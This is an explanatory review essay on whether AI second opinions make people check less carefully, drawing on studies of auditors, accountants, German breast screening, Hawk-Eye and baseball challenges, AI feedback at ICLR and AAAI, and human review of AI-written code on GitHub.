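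Generative AI could affect motivation as well as trust. *How Does Generative AI Automation Affect Auditors' Motivation and Judgment Quality?* describes a plan by Holmstrom and Peters to have auditors either complete a task on loan losses or prompt an AI to complete it. They would then measure the auditors' motivation and their judgement on a later task. They predict that using the AI will lower both. Peters found no carry-over in earlier work, which is a reason to doubt the prediction about judgement. When Holmstrom and Peters wrote the plan, they knew of no earlier study of how automation affects auditors' motivation.

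### Working harder for a reviewer

Researchers have measured effort more directly when the second opinion comes from a person. Brazel, Agoglia and Hatfield (2004), in *Electronic versus face-to-face review*, compared two groups of auditors judging whether a company could stay in business. One group expected to discuss their work with a reviewer in person, and the other expected the reviewer to send comments electronically. Those who expected a meeting made better judgements and spent longer on them, according to a summary by Carrasco (2016), in *The Effect of Off-Site Audit Work on the Judgment Quality and Development*. Both groups expected a review, so the extra effort must have come from the prospect of facing the reviewer.

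When a preparer puts in less effort, the reviewer may not make up for it. Agoglia, Hatfield and Brazel found in *The effects of audit review format on the quality of workpaper documentation* that preparers documented their work less well for an electronic review. The reviewers didn't notice or compensate for the weaker documentation, and their own judgements suffered. One person's lapse can therefore also make the next person less likely to catch errors.

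Carrasco tested whether the mere presence of another person affects how people review work. She had accounting students review workpapers containing eight planted errors, either alone or in a room with a woman playing an audit manager. The students knew that she was playing a part, that she was working on something else, and that she would not review their work. Even so, the 30 students who shared the room with her spent 18.2 minutes on the review and found 1.30 errors on average, compared with 15.2 minutes and 0.76 errors for the 37 who worked alone.

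Effort and accuracy both rose here, and longer working time does not seem to explain the whole gain in accuracy. Most of the benefit went to students who had just prepared similar workpapers. They found an average of 1.57 errors with others present and 0.68 alone, while students who had only reviewed such papers found 1.06 and 0.83. Even the best group missed four-fifths of the errors. These results fit the idea that the presence of others helps most with familiar tasks, although the difference between the two groups is only clear for mechanical errors, such as a missing signature. Having others present made no clear difference to how many conceptual errors students found, such as an investment in the wrong category.

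In *The Effect of Process Accountability on the Evaluation of Audit Evidence*, an experiment with practising auditors, reviewers who had to document how they carried out their review found more errors and agreed with the preparer less often than those who did not. They also put in more effort, taking longer and looking at more information.

A survey found something similar. Hardies, Janssen and colleagues, in *Using Field-Based Evidence to Understand the Antecedents to Auditors' Skeptical Actions*, asked more than 600 auditors in six firms about one of their own audits. How accountable they felt was among the best predictors of how sceptically they said they had acted. But the auditors rated themselves on both, and people who like to think of themselves as conscientious may overstate both.

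An AI that leaves comments in a file is more like a reviewer who sends comments electronically than a manager who reviews the work in person. If people work harder because they will have to face someone, they may put in little extra effort for an AI review until a colleague asks about its comments.

### Sharing an audit with a colleague or another firm

Auditors review each other's work, but they can also divide a task, which gives each more opportunity to loaf. In *The effects of work division and technology on auditor engagement and performance*, Pearson (2025) had accounting students do audit work alone, divide it with a colleague or divide it with a technological tool. They performed significantly worse when they divided the work with a colleague than when they worked alone or with the tool, apparently because they were less engaged in the work.

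This is the opposite of what we would expect if people were especially complacent about machines. Perhaps the students still felt responsible for the tool's share of the work, whereas a colleague could take part of the blame. Peters's auditors were judging work that the tool had already finished, while Pearson's students still had their own part to do, which may be why the tool did harm in only one of the experiments.

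The same incentives arise between firms. France requires many listed companies to appoint two audit firms, which divide the work, review each other's files and sign a single opinion. Each firm bears the full cost of its own extra hours but shares the benefit with its partner, so each has a reason to do less and rely on the other, especially if the other is larger and more expert. But each also has reasons to check carefully, because the opinion it signs covers anything its partner missed and a competitor will read its files.

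Pearson's experiment with students suggests that the first incentive can be stronger, but it was short and tested individuals with no reputation or legal liability at stake, so it doesn't show how many hours firms put in. Audit fees would also be a poor guide to hours, because two firms can charge more in total simply by duplicating work. A proper test would compare the hours each firm spends on similar risks, and the errors it finds, in joint and ordinary audits.

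### Accountants using AI at work

Accountants who keep a company's books increasingly check an AI's output the way auditors do. *Human + AI in Accounting* (Choi and Xie, 2025) combined a survey of 277 accountants with records of hundreds of thousands of transactions from 79 small and medium-sized firms. Accountants who used AI supported 55 per cent more clients a week. They may have checked each client's books less, or the AI may have spared them typing without changing how much they checked.

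Stanford's business school reports that senior accountants in the study tended to step in when the AI's confidence dropped. Junior staff more often accepted its output, even when the software had marked it as uncertain, and gained less from using it. CFO Dive, a trade news site, quotes the researchers as saying that less experienced accountants may also make too little use of the AI's suggestions. So junior staff may be poor at judging when to rely on the AI, rather than simply trusting it too much.

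Like the fact-checkers, the senior accountants cut their effort least where the AI was unsure. This does not protect against transactions that the AI misclassifies with high confidence, because neither the senior nor the junior accountant has a reason to check them.

Accountants who step in more often than their junior colleagues also may not be working harder than they would without AI. Choi and Xie's records don't allow a clean comparison, because firms chose whether to use AI, and those that adopt it early may have better staff or faster-growing businesses. The survey has a similar limitation, since almost all the respondents used one company's software, as *Some good news for human accountants in the face of generative AI* (2025) points out. Choi and Xie registered a further experiment, with about 300 accountants and random assignment, partly to address this problem.

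Staffing figures are an even weaker measure of effort. In *How Does Artificial Intelligence Shape Audit Firms?*, Law and Shen (2025) found that audit offices that adopted AI increased employment by an average of 4.3 per cent. An office with more people might examine each client more closely, or it might take on more clients.

### What regulators have found

Audit firms could answer some of these questions from their own records, but the largest British firms had not tried to. The *Thematic Review* (2025), published in June by the Financial Reporting Council (FRC), the UK's audit regulator, examined how the six largest firms (the Big Four, BDO and Forvis Mazars) approve AI and other automated tools. All six used such tools to assess risks and gather evidence. According to Scottish Financial News' *FRC: Major accounting firms using AI without quality oversight*, the FRC found "no formal monitoring"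 by the firms to quantify the tools' effect on audit quality. The firms mainly tracked how much staff used the tools.

Usage measures adoption. Two auditors who open a tool on every audit will have the same usage record, even if one tests its output thoroughly and the other copies it straight into the file. The FRC encouraged firms to define measures of the effect on quality. A news report reposted by CAalley adds that firms had begun to modernise their oversight since the review began, but that a KPMG executive called quantifying the impact a "subjective matter". A firm could measure part of the impact objectively by using test cases with planted errors to compare how well its staff check with and without the tool.

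The FRC has since issued guidance on generative AI and on AI agents, which carry out tasks with some independence. The guidance leaves ultimate responsibility for audits with the human auditor, according to ICAS's *FRC issues new guidance to support audit firms using emerging AI technologies*, but that doesn't establish whether the auditor checked the AI's work.

In the United States, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) inspects the auditors of listed companies. *Complex Estimates and Auditor Reliance on Artificial Intelligence* notes that the PCAOB had criticised auditors for giving too little weight to their firms' human specialists, while some regulators worried that auditors would give too much weight to new technology. In a proposal hosted on the PCAOB's website, the academics Holmstrom and Peters argue that inspectors will need new ways to assess how AI affects auditors'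 work. This is their recommendation, not a PCAOB finding about what American firms measure.

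## Field evidence from breast screening, tennis and peer review

Audit firms have mostly not measured how AI affects their staff's checking, but organisations in a few other fields have kept records that researchers could use. In German breast screening, professional tennis and the review of research papers, a person decides first and an AI system may then challenge the decision. These are real decisions, so mistakes have consequences that laboratory studies can't reproduce.

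### The safety-net alert in German breast screening

*Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) reports the results of PRAIM, a study in which 119 radiologists screened 461,818 women at 12 German sites between July 2021 and February 2023. Two radiologists read each woman's scan independently. If either found something suspicious, they discussed it with a head radiologist in a consensus conference. Each radiologist could choose, scan by scan, whether to use AI software from Vara, a company whose staff were among the study's authors.

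The software tagged the least suspicious scans as "normal" in the worklist, so radiologists saw the tag before they read the scan. It also identified the most suspicious 1.5 per cent but did not reveal these at first. If a radiologist judged one of them unsuspicious, an alert called the safety net marked the suspicious area. She then had to reconsider and accept or reject the suggestion.

The AI group consisted of 260,739 women whose scans at least one radiologist had read with the software. Of these scans, 3,959 qualified for the alert, but it appeared on only 2,233, presumably because the radiologists had already marked the rest as suspicious. Radiologists changed their assessment after 1,077 of the alerts, and 204 of those women turned out to have cancer. They rejected more than half of the alerts, so they weren't simply giving in to the software. The study could not measure how many of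 the rejected alerts marked real cancers, because that takes two or three years of follow-up.

The median reading time was 16 seconds for scans tagged normal, 30 seconds for unclassified scans and 99 seconds for safety-net scans. These times don't show whether the AI moved radiologists' effort from easy scans to risky ones, because the researchers had no technical means of recording reading times for the control group. Radiologists working without AI might read the scans tagged normal just as fast, since the AI uses that tag when there is little to examine. Safety-net scans may take longer because the signs of cancer are faint or ambiguous, and the 99 seconds may also cover two readings, one before the alert and one after it.

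Radiologists' habits and a limit in Vara's software make the reading times even harder to interpret. Some radiologists read all the tagged scans in Vara's software, which could list them one after another, and then switched to their usual software for the rest. Reading easy scans in a row may be quick with or without a tag. For part of the study, Vara's software also couldn't zoom in on all four images at once, which may have slowed the reading of suspicious scans.

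The AI also assessed the control group's scans, so with reading times for that group, the researchers could have fairly compared scans that the AI rated normal with and without a visible tag. Radiologists sent 5.2 per cent of the normal-rated scans in the AI group to a consensus conference, compared with 5.1 per cent in the control group. This suggests that they weren't passing tagged scans without checking them properly, although for 59 per cent of the women in the AI group, only one of the two radiologists was using the software.

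Radiologists found cancer in 1.3 of every 10,000 scans rated normal in the AI group and 2.3 of every 10,000 in the control group. They may have searched less carefully when a scan was tagged normal, but these rates come from only 20 cancers in one group and 25 in the other, and chance could produce a gap close to that size. The groups also differed because radiologists chose which scans to read with AI.

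If the tag did reduce radiologists' effort, the reduction was probably sensible. In the AI group, they found cancer in about one in 7,700 scans with the tag and one in 64 without it. Eisemann and colleagues calculated that the AI group's detection rate would still have been 16.7 per cent higher than the control group's if nobody had read the tagged scans.

Radiologists found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women in the AI group and 5.7 in the control group, after adjustment for who read the scans and how the AI had rated them. They recalled about the same share of women in both groups. The 204 cancers found after an alert amount to about 0.8 per 1,000 women, so the alert could account for most of the gain even if radiologists' first readings were no more careful than before. The second radiologist might have found some of these cancers without the alert, so Eisemann and colleagues go too far when they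 write that the cancers would otherwise have been missed.

### Tennis officials under Hawk-Eye

Accuracy is easier to measure in tennis, because a ball lands either in or out. From 2006, players at many tournaments could challenge an official's call and have it reviewed by Hawk-Eye, a camera system that reconstructs where the ball landed with an average error of 3.6 mm. A screen in the stadium shows the result, so everyone sees when the officials were wrong. Players have two or three challenges per set and lose one only when a challenge fails.

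*Human Responses to Algorithmic Correction* (Almog, Gauriot and colleagues, 2026) compares officials' original calls in 109 men's tennis matches played before players could challenge calls and 589 played afterwards. Hawk-Eye had already recorded where the balls landed in the earlier matches, so the researchers could judge both sets of calls by the same standard.

Once players could challenge calls, tennis officials called more close balls in. The share of balls wrongly called in rose by 8.6 percentage points, from about 25 per cent, among those that landed up to 20 mm outside the line, while the share wrongly called out fell by 4.1 points among those that landed up to 20 mm inside it.

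The likely reason is that a wrong "out" call is more awkward to correct. If officials call a ball in and Hawk-Eye shows that it was out, the player who hit it normally loses the point. But a wrong "out" call stops the rally, so the umpire in charge has to decide whether the opponent could have returned the ball, and either award the point or have it replayed. The players can then dispute that decision.

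The evidence for this shift is good but not conclusive. The earlier matches came from only seven tournaments. A test suited to such a small number gave p-values of 0.05 for the rise in wrong "in" calls and 0.26 for the fall in wrong "out" calls. The contrast between balls just outside the line and balls up to 40 mm inside it was clearer (p = 0.03). When the researchers compared only tournaments they had observed both with and without challenges, that contrast shrank by almost a third and its p-value rose to 0.15.

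Officials' accuracy shows no sign that they paid less attention because Hawk-Eye could correct their mistakes. For balls within 100 mm of the line, their error rate fell by 1.1 percentage points (standard error 0.8), and the true change could plausibly be anywhere from a fall of 2.7 points to a rise of 0.5. This makes serious slacking unlikely, but it isn't firm evidence that officials took more care. The researchers could not observe effort itself.

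Officials may have taken more care when players could challenge their calls. For balls landing between 20 and 100 mm from the line, where an attentive official should nearly always be right, the error rate fell by about two percentage points on both serves and other shots. On serves within 20 mm of the line, which are probably too fast for extra attention to help much, it rose by about seven percentage points. But nearly all the matches without challenges took place earlier, so officials may simply have improved over time.

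Earlier versions of the study put more weight on an overall improvement. *When the Strike Zone Becomes Algorithmic* (Lee, Han and colleagues, 2026) cites the study as finding that Hawk-Eye review reduced officials' errors on close calls, and as attributing the shift towards calling balls "in" to the psychological burden of being overruled. The November 2026 version makes the shift between types of error its main finding and treats overall accuracy as secondary.

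During a match, officials were also 11.5 percentage points more likely to call later close balls "in" after Hawk-Eye had reversed an "out" call than after it had upheld one. After a reversed "in" call, they shifted 6.7 points toward calling balls "out", though the evidence for that is weaker. These comparisons are less reliable than an experiment because players choose which calls to challenge, but they fit the idea that officials try to avoid repeating a mistake everyone has just seen.

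The table shows errors per 100 balls landing within 100 mm of the line, without adjustment for differences between the matches.

| | Wrong "in" calls | Wrong "out" calls | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original calls, no challenges allowed | 5.6 | 8.3 | 13.9 |
| Original calls, challenges allowed | 6.2 | 6.3 | 12.5 |
| Left after challenges | 4.1 | 4.9 | 9.0 |

Challenges corrected only about 28 per cent of the officials' mistakes, so if officials had relaxed because Hawk-Eye was there, most of their extra errors would have stood. This may be one reason they didn't relax.

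If officials had kept calling as they did before, the same rates of correction would have left 10.2 errors instead of 9.0. The change in their calls therefore reduced the total number of errors, but Almog and colleagues calculate that it still made matters worse if a wrong "in" call does more than about four times as much harm as a wrong "out" call.

### Baseball umpires in 2026

Major League Baseball adopted a similar system in 2026. When a batter doesn't swing, the umpire calls the pitch a strike if it passed through the strike zone and a ball if it didn't. The batter, pitcher or catcher can challenge the call, and a camera system makes the final ruling in public. Lee and colleagues studied 4.1 million calls from 2015 to 2026, and 8,447 challenges from 2026, of which 54 per cent succeeded.

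They measured where umpires drew the edge of the strike zone separately from how sharply umpires drew it. The narrower the band in which similar pitches are sometimes called balls and sometimes strikes, the sharper the edge. Sharpness is closer to a measure of care than location is, because an umpire who watches more closely should call the same pitch more consistently. In 2026 the edge moved inwards by more than expected from the trend of earlier seasons. Sharpness kept improving, but no faster than before.

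The errors on fastballs show the same thing. Umpires called strikes on 42 per cent of fastballs just outside the automated zone between 2015 and 2025, but on only 25 per cent in 2026. They called balls on about 15 per cent of those just inside it in both periods. Closer attention should have reduced both kinds of error. The league also redefined the strike zone in 2026, and the researchers judged the earlier calls by the new definition too, so some of the apparent improvement may come from the redefinition and not from the challenges.

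After the system changed a ball to a strike, the umpire's strike zone expanded at that edge for the rest of the game. Lee and colleagues found no sign of this expansion at the start of his next game, but their estimates are too imprecise to rule out a small one. The zone seemed to shrink after the system changed a strike to a ball, but that result could be due to chance.

Almog and colleagues also cite *Avoiding Being Caught* (Michopoulos and colleagues, 2026), which found that umpires' calls can shift within a game when the pressure from challenges is lopsided. Like the tennis study, it suggests that umpires respond to which mistakes are likely to be exposed, but neither study shows whether they tried harder. Slightly more direct evidence comes from QuesTec, an older camera system that baseball used to monitor umpires. Lee and colleagues describe a study by Bradbury that found some evidence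 of less shirking under QuesTec but also emphasised that umpires were responding to instructions from the league.

### AI feedback to reviewers at ICLR 2025

Peer reviewers, unlike tennis umpires, can choose how long to spend checking. In *Can LLM feedback enhance review quality?*, Thakkar, Yuksekgonul and colleagues (2025) ran a randomised trial with the reviewers of ICLR 2025, a leading machine-learning conference. About an hour after a reviewer submitted a review, a system built on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.5 sent comments on it. The system checked for vague criticisms, questions the paper had already answered, and unprofessional remarks. Only the reviewer and the conference's programme chairs could see the feedback, and the reviewer could ignore it. This was not strictly an AI second opinion, because the system assessed the review and gave no verdict on the paper.

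The researchers randomly selected 22,467 reviews to receive feedback and 22,364 to receive none. Reviewers revised 26.6 per cent of the reviews that received feedback, compared with 9.4 per cent of those in the control group. This comparison somewhat overstates the effect of the feedback, because the system sent none for about 16 per cent of the selected reviews, mostly ones that were already good. Even if reviewers revised none of those, they revised 22.4 per cent of all the selected reviews, 13 points more than in the control group.

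Reviews selected for feedback grew by an average of 21 words after submission, and control reviews by 7. Reviews revised after feedback grew by 80 words, but their reviewers may have been unusually diligent. Reviewers who submitted early, for instance, were more likely to revise. However, ICLR's *Leveraging LLM feedback to enhance review quality* points out that the average for all selected reviews understates the effect on reviewers who used the feedback, because it includes many who ignored it.

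The discussions that followed were also slightly longer. Authors wrote an average of 855 words in reply to selected reviews and 807 in reply to the others, and reviewers then answered with an average of 116 words instead of 110. Thakkar and colleagues interpret this as greater engagement. They might be right, but authors may also have written more because the criticisms were more specific, and reviewers because they had longer replies to answer. The feedback had no clear effect on which papers the conference accepted.

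A longer review is not necessarily better, nor does it always reflect more work. One reviewer complained that a paper applied its method to only one kind of visual task. The AI suggested asking how the method might be adapted to others and gave two example questions. The reviewer pasted these into the review, which added 23 words but took no further thought about the paper. Another reviewer criticised an assumption without explaining why. After the AI asked for reasons, this reviewer compared the paper with two earlier ones and pointed the authors to an appendix in one of them, which must have taken real work.

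Two AI researchers compared original and revised reviews without knowing which was which, and preferred the revised one in 89 of 100 cases. But Thakkar and colleagues chose these cases from reviewers who had adopted more than 60 per cent of the suggestions they received. They also cite research showing that length strongly biases people who judge reviews. The result is good evidence that following the advice usually improved a review's wording and detail. It doesn't show that the average review improved much, since reviewers adopted only 17.7 per cent of all suggestions. It also doesn't show that reviewers judged the papers more accurately.

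Reviewers' own accounts suggest that many made only light revisions. Chen, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *What Happens When Reviewers Receive AI Feedback in Their Reviews?*, surveyed 51 people who had received the feedback and interviewed nine of them. Those who revised mostly added explanations or clarified their wording, and one said the changes affected the language but not the decisions. Those who didn't revise often found the suggestions redundant or unhelpful, though one said they might have been lazy. More experienced reviewers were less likely to revise. On average, the reviewers did not say the AI made them feel less accountable for their reviews. But 57 per cent of those surveyed had revised, about twice the rate in the trial, so they were probably more interested in the feedback than most reviewers.

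The trial can't show whether people write a more careful or a lazier first draft when they expect an AI to comment on it. Feedback arrived only after reviewers had submitted their reviews, and those in the control group had as much reason to expect it as the others.

### AI-written reviews at AAAI-26

The AAAI-26 conference, which reviewed its papers in late 2025, went further and had an AI system write full reviews. Biswas, Schoepp and colleagues (2026) report in *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* that all 22,977 papers in the main track's full review received a clearly labelled AI review alongside at least two human reviews. The AI gave no scores and did not replace any human reviewers.

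This trial shows almost nothing about how hard the human reviewers worked. Every paper had an AI review, so there was no control group, and the researchers did not measure the time people spent. In a voluntary survey, 13.8 per cent of the reviewers and committee members who answered said the AI review had changed their evaluation or interpretation of the paper, while 55.6 per cent said it had not. People who didn't change their minds may have checked the AI's points carefully and rejected them, or may not have read them.

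The survey gives reasons to expect effects in both directions. Nearly half of these respondents said the AI had raised concerns a human reviewer would have struggled to find, which might tempt people to leave technical checking to it. Others complained that the AI reviews were long and fussy and made extra work. A conference could find out which effect is larger by withholding the AI review from a random half of its papers until the human reviews were in, and comparing how many real errors people found in each half.

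### Publicity and the cost of a correction

People in the German clinics, on the tennis court and at ICLR committed to a decision before the AI challenged it. The radiologists' decisions were only partly independent, because they could tell from a missing "normal" tag that the AI had not cleared the scan.

| | Screening alert | Hawk-Eye | ICLR feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| What triggers a challenge | A radiologist calls a highly suspicious scan normal | A player disputes a call | The AI finds a weakness in a submitted review |
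| Who sees it | The radiologist | Players, officials and the crowd | The reviewer and programme chairs |
| Who has the final say | The radiologist, then her colleagues | Hawk-Eye | The reviewer |
| What a correction costs the person | A second look, then a consensus conference | A public reversal and perhaps an argument | Some rewriting |
| What researchers measured | Reading time, without a control group | Accuracy | Revisions and length |

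Tennis officials were corrected in public, which may help to explain why they stayed accurate while about three-quarters of the ICLR reviewers left their reviews unchanged. But the officials also had no choice about being corrected, and Hawk-Eye was almost always right. They had less effort to save, too, because a line judge has to stand at the line whether or not she concentrates, while a reviewer saves time by ignoring a suggestion. Nor was the publicity entirely new, since broadcasters had already used Hawk-Eye replays to expose wrong calls before players were allowed to challenge them.

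The burden of being corrected offers a more specific explanation, because it can also predict which mistakes people will try to avoid. The German alert appears only when a radiologist calls a scan normal, so she could avoid it by calling more scans suspicious, just as tennis officials made fewer of their awkward "out" calls. There is no sign in PRAIM that radiologists did this. After adjustment, 113 of every 1,000 women in the AI group had their scans discussed at a consensus conference, compared with 111 in the control group, and recalls did not rise. An alert takes a radiologist a minute or so, and her colleagues may never hear of it. Calling another scan suspicious leads to a discussion with those colleagues and may frighten a healthy woman, so she has little reason to do it just to avoid the alert.

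## Code review in repositories, surveys and experiments

Programmers check each other's work much as conference reviewers check papers. One programmer proposes a change to a program's code, which the code-sharing website GitHub calls a pull request. Others read it, comment on particular lines and ask for corrections. Somebody then decides whether to merge the change into the program. Reviewers look for bugs, but also use reviews to keep up with how the program works and to teach newer colleagues.

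AI can take part in code review as a reviewer or as the author of the code. An AI reviewer gives a second opinion on code that a person also reviews. When AI writes the code, the human reviewer may be the only one who checks it. Someone working with an AI reviewer may leave bugs for it to find, while someone reviewing AI-written code may expect few bugs. AI authors also produce a lot of code, so reviewers may have less time for each change even if their attitude stays the same.

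### GitHub's Copilot reviewer

GitHub introduced an AI reviewer, Copilot Reviewer, in February 2025. In *Does the AI Reviewer Alleviate or Aggravate the Maintenance Burden?*, Xu, Medappa and Tunc (2026) studied its effect on maintainers, the people who look after a project's code. They compared 689 maintainers who started using it with 1,902 who did not, over the two years to February 2026.

Maintainers who adopted Copilot Reviewer handled about 10 per cent more changes than expected from the comparison group's trend, and each change had about 14 per cent more comments. Submissions from people surged in the first month, then fell, eventually to below the comparison group's level. Submissions from bots, or automated accounts, kept rising. Most of these bots were simple programs that follow fixed rules to do routine maintenance, not AI systems.

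Copilot may not have caused the increase, because maintainers chose whether and when to use it. Some might have turned it on because they expected a busy month. The extra comments also don't show that people wrote more, since the count may include comments written by Copilot.

At any given moment, a person's change that Copilot had reviewed was about 4 per cent more likely to be merged than a change Copilot had not reviewed, and a bot's change that Copilot had reviewed was about 21 per cent less likely. Xu and colleagues conclude that AI review makes handling people's changes more efficient, while bots' changes take longer. But they compared both groups with all the changes Copilot had not reviewed, whether from people or bots. If bots' changes always take longer to merge, these results could appear even if Copilot had no effect.

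Faster merging would also be weak evidence of how carefully people read. If a change stays open for two days and a maintainer spends 20 minutes of that time reading it, doubling her reading time or skipping the reading altogether would alter the time to merge by less than 1 per cent. She might merge a change sooner because Copilot's comments had led the author to fix the bugs before she looked, or because she assumed that Copilot had found them all. The researchers did not measure reading time or count the bugs that got through.

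### How people review code written by AI

In *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For*, Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues (2026) compared reviews of AI-written and human-written changes in the same GitHub projects. People commented on 30.1 per cent of the 9,616 AI-written changes and 30.8 per cent of the 5,574 human-written ones. The researchers classed 94 per cent of people's comments on human-written changes as evaluative, but only 66 per cent of those on AI-written changes. Most of the other comments on AI-written changes were instructions to an AI system, for example to fix a failed check.

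The difference is smaller than it looks. The "evaluative" category includes every comment that isn't an instruction to an AI or a message to or from other automated tools, even "thanks" and "lgtm" (looks good to me). Instructions can also come from careful reading, because a reviewer who tells an AI to fix a bug may have had to find the bug first. Among changes that people commented on, they wrote an average of 1.4 evaluative comments on each AI-written change and 2.4 on each human-written one. Including their instructions to AI systems raises the first figure to 2.0 and leaves the second at 2.4. The researchers did not adjust for the size of the changes, and the data don't show who read the code without commenting.

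*Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review* (2026) reports that human reviewers had 11.8 per cent more rounds of discussion on AI-generated code than on human-written code. The reviewers may have been more persistent, or the code may have needed more correction.

Often no person comments on an AI-written change. In a larger set of popular projects, Duma and colleagues found no recorded review for 61 per cent of these changes, and 59 per cent of those with a review had comments only from AI systems. In *On the Footprints of Reviewer Bots' Feedback on Agentic Pull Requests*, Fatima, Nawaz and colleagues (2026) found that when automated reviewers left more comments on an AI-written change, the comments were less relevant on average and the change took longer to merge. Long lists of weak comments may slow people down, but difficult changes probably attract more comments and take longer anyway.

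Reviewers may also become less careful as they get used to AI-written code. In *Habituation at the Gate*, Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026) followed 400 people who each reviewed at least ten AI-written changes during the first seven months of 2025. From the first tenth of their reviews to the last, the approval rate rose from 27.9 to 42.4 per cent, while comments on particular lines fell from 1.01 to 0.79 per review. Approval of human-written changes in the same projects fell over roughly the same period. The researchers think the most likely explanation is habituation, in which reviewers inspect less after repeated good experiences.

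The researchers argue that reviewers who had only learned to trust the AI would approve more changes but inspect them just as deeply, and so would not comment less. But comments often point out faults, so better code would lead to more approvals and fewer comments even if reviewers were just as careful. All four main AI systems were updated in 2025, and the researchers had no measure of code quality. Their analysis links the rise in approval to each reviewer's experience rather than the date, but the two are hard to separate because reviewers gain experience over time.

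*Beyond Lexical Metrics* (2026), a follow-up study, found that the rise in approval remained after accounting for the size of the changes. In its data, half of people's comments on particular lines had 11 words or fewer, and about a quarter had five or fewer, so comments provide little evidence.

Another study seems to show the opposite trend. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (Agarwal, Miller and colleagues, 2026) found that over 50 per cent of merged AI-written changes in mid-2025 had not been reviewed by a person. By early 2026, that share had fallen towards the steady rate for human-written changes, about 14 per cent. The two findings could both be true, because the habituation data end in July 2025, around when this decline begins, and because people can review more of a project's changes while looking less closely at each one.

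The answer also depends on who counts as a reviewer. For 40 per cent of the AI-written changes, the only person who examined the code was the programmer who had asked the AI to write it. AI-written code gets independent review more often than human-written code if she counts as an independent reviewer, and less often if she counts as the author.

An experiment can separate what reviewers believe about the code from the quality of the code itself. In *Same Scrutiny, More Time*, Khojah, Gomes de Oliveira Neto and colleagues (2026) tracked the eyes of 32 software practitioners as they reviewed four short files. People had written all of the code, but the researchers labelled some parts as AI-generated and varied which participants saw the labels. Participants looked at labelled code for up to 60 per cent longer, but their eyes moved across it in steps of similar length, which the researchers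 take as a sign that they were equally thorough.

Believing that an AI wrote the code doesn't seem to make people careless immediately, at least when researchers are tracking their eye movements. The labels may have attracted attention for other reasons, because they were highlighted and included the instruction supposedly given to the AI, which 14 participants used in their review. The researchers did not measure how many bugs people found, and a one-hour session couldn't show whether reviewers would become less careful over months.

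### What reviewers report

Newman, Bird and colleagues (2026), in *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices*, interviewed 24 developers at a large software company and surveyed 2,590. Of those who could compare their work before and after AI-assisted coding, 47 per cent said it had become more common for them to review code less thoroughly than they wanted, and 19 per cent said it had become less common. Sixty per cent said they received overly large changes more often. One interviewee said of people waiting for a review that "they want an approval, they don't want a review".

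Some reviewers may be shifting their effort rather than reducing it. Seventy-one per cent said they now concentrated more on matters such as a change's design and purpose. These reviewers may write fewer comments on individual lines but think as hard as before.

People who used AI for review reported slightly more difficulty keeping up with the volume of reviews than people who didn't. This may be because people who are already overwhelmed have the most reason to try AI. One interviewee, for example, built an AI review tool because reviews could otherwise have taken up his whole working day.

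AI could therefore be helping the people who report the most difficulty. In the same survey, 78 per cent said AI had improved the quality of their reviews, and 68 per cent said it had made them faster. But 46 per cent said they worried at least half the time that their own review was insufficient after relying on AI. Only 9 per cent of the people contacted responded, and those with strong feelings about AI may have been more likely to respond.

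Rahman, Alam and colleagues (2026), in *Who Pays the Review Cost?*, surveyed 239 practitioners in 31 countries about AI-written changes. Respondents said their effort depended on whether the change had a clear purpose and limited scope, whether it had been properly tested, and whether an identifiable person would answer questions and maintain the code after merging. They did not reject changes simply because an AI had written them. These answers are self-reported, and many of the same conditions would also make human-written code easier to review.

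### Starting from an automated review

Tufano, Martin-Lopez and colleagues (2024), in *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews*, tested what happens when people see an AI's review before writing their own. Twenty-nine professional developers completed 72 reviews of small programs in which the researchers had planted problems, such as duplicated code, misleading documentation and logic bugs. Developers started a third of the reviews from scratch and another third from a review by ChatGPT, which then ran on GPT-4. They started the rest from a supposedly AI-generated review that listed every planted problem. The researchers had written that review themselves and used ChatGPT only to reword it. Developers could keep, edit or delete the comments they were given and add their own.

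| | From scratch | From ChatGPT's review | From the complete review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planted problems found (median) | 50% | 50% | 100% |
| All problems reported (mean) | 7.7 | 11.8 | 9.6 |
| Different lines commented on, across all developers | 484 | 371 | 407 |
| Minutes spent (mean) | 42 | 56 | 57 |

Developers who started from ChatGPT's review found no more of the planted problems than those who started from scratch, even though ChatGPT had already identified 42 per cent of them on average. If they had searched as well as developers working alone and added ChatGPT's findings, they might have found about 71 per cent, provided that they and ChatGPT didn't tend to miss the same problems. But the experiment was small, and the uncertainty in its estimates suggests that developers with ChatGPT's review could plausibly find anywhere from a third to two-thirds of the problems on average.

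The developers still looked for problems themselves. On average, they kept seven of the problems in ChatGPT's review and added nearly five of their own. But other developers rated ChatGPT's additional findings as less serious, on average, than the planted problems, so the longer reviews were not much better at identifying serious problems.

AI reviews also led developers to comment on the same places. Each developer commented on about as many lines as before, but the group covered fewer different lines. A team that assigns two reviewers to a change could lose much of the benefit if both start from the same AI review. However, comments are an imperfect record of where people looked.

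The AI reviews did not save time. Average time increased, but developers varied enough that the increase could be due to chance. Even developers with the complete review had to read its comments and check them against the code. The researchers suggest showing an automated review only after the person has inspected the code.

An experiment with human comments had a more encouraging result. In *Primers or Reminders?* (Spadini, Çalikli and Bacchelli, 2020), 85 developers reviewed code with or without an existing comment about a bug. The researchers expected the comment to help reviewers find another bug of the same type but distract them from a different type. The comment helped only when it was about a bug that reviewers rarely look for, a failure to check whether a value is missing. Reviewers who saw a comment were not detectably worse at finding the other type of bug.

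Spadini and colleagues conclude that existing comments act as helpful reminders. But with 85 people divided between two pieces of code and two conditions, they could have missed a modest distracting effect. A single comment may also affect people differently from a full review, because it points out one bug without suggesting that anyone has checked the rest of the code. ChatGPT's reviews listed about nine problems on average, which could have given the impression that all the code had already been checked.

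Developers may prefer to see the AI's review first. *Rethinking Code Review Workflows with LLM Assistance* (2025) describes a trial of two tools at WirelessCar, a Swedish company. One presented an AI review immediately, and the other answered questions on request. Developers generally preferred the immediate review, though this depended on how well they knew the code and how serious the change was. The trial measured preferences, which may differ from what helps developers find bugs.

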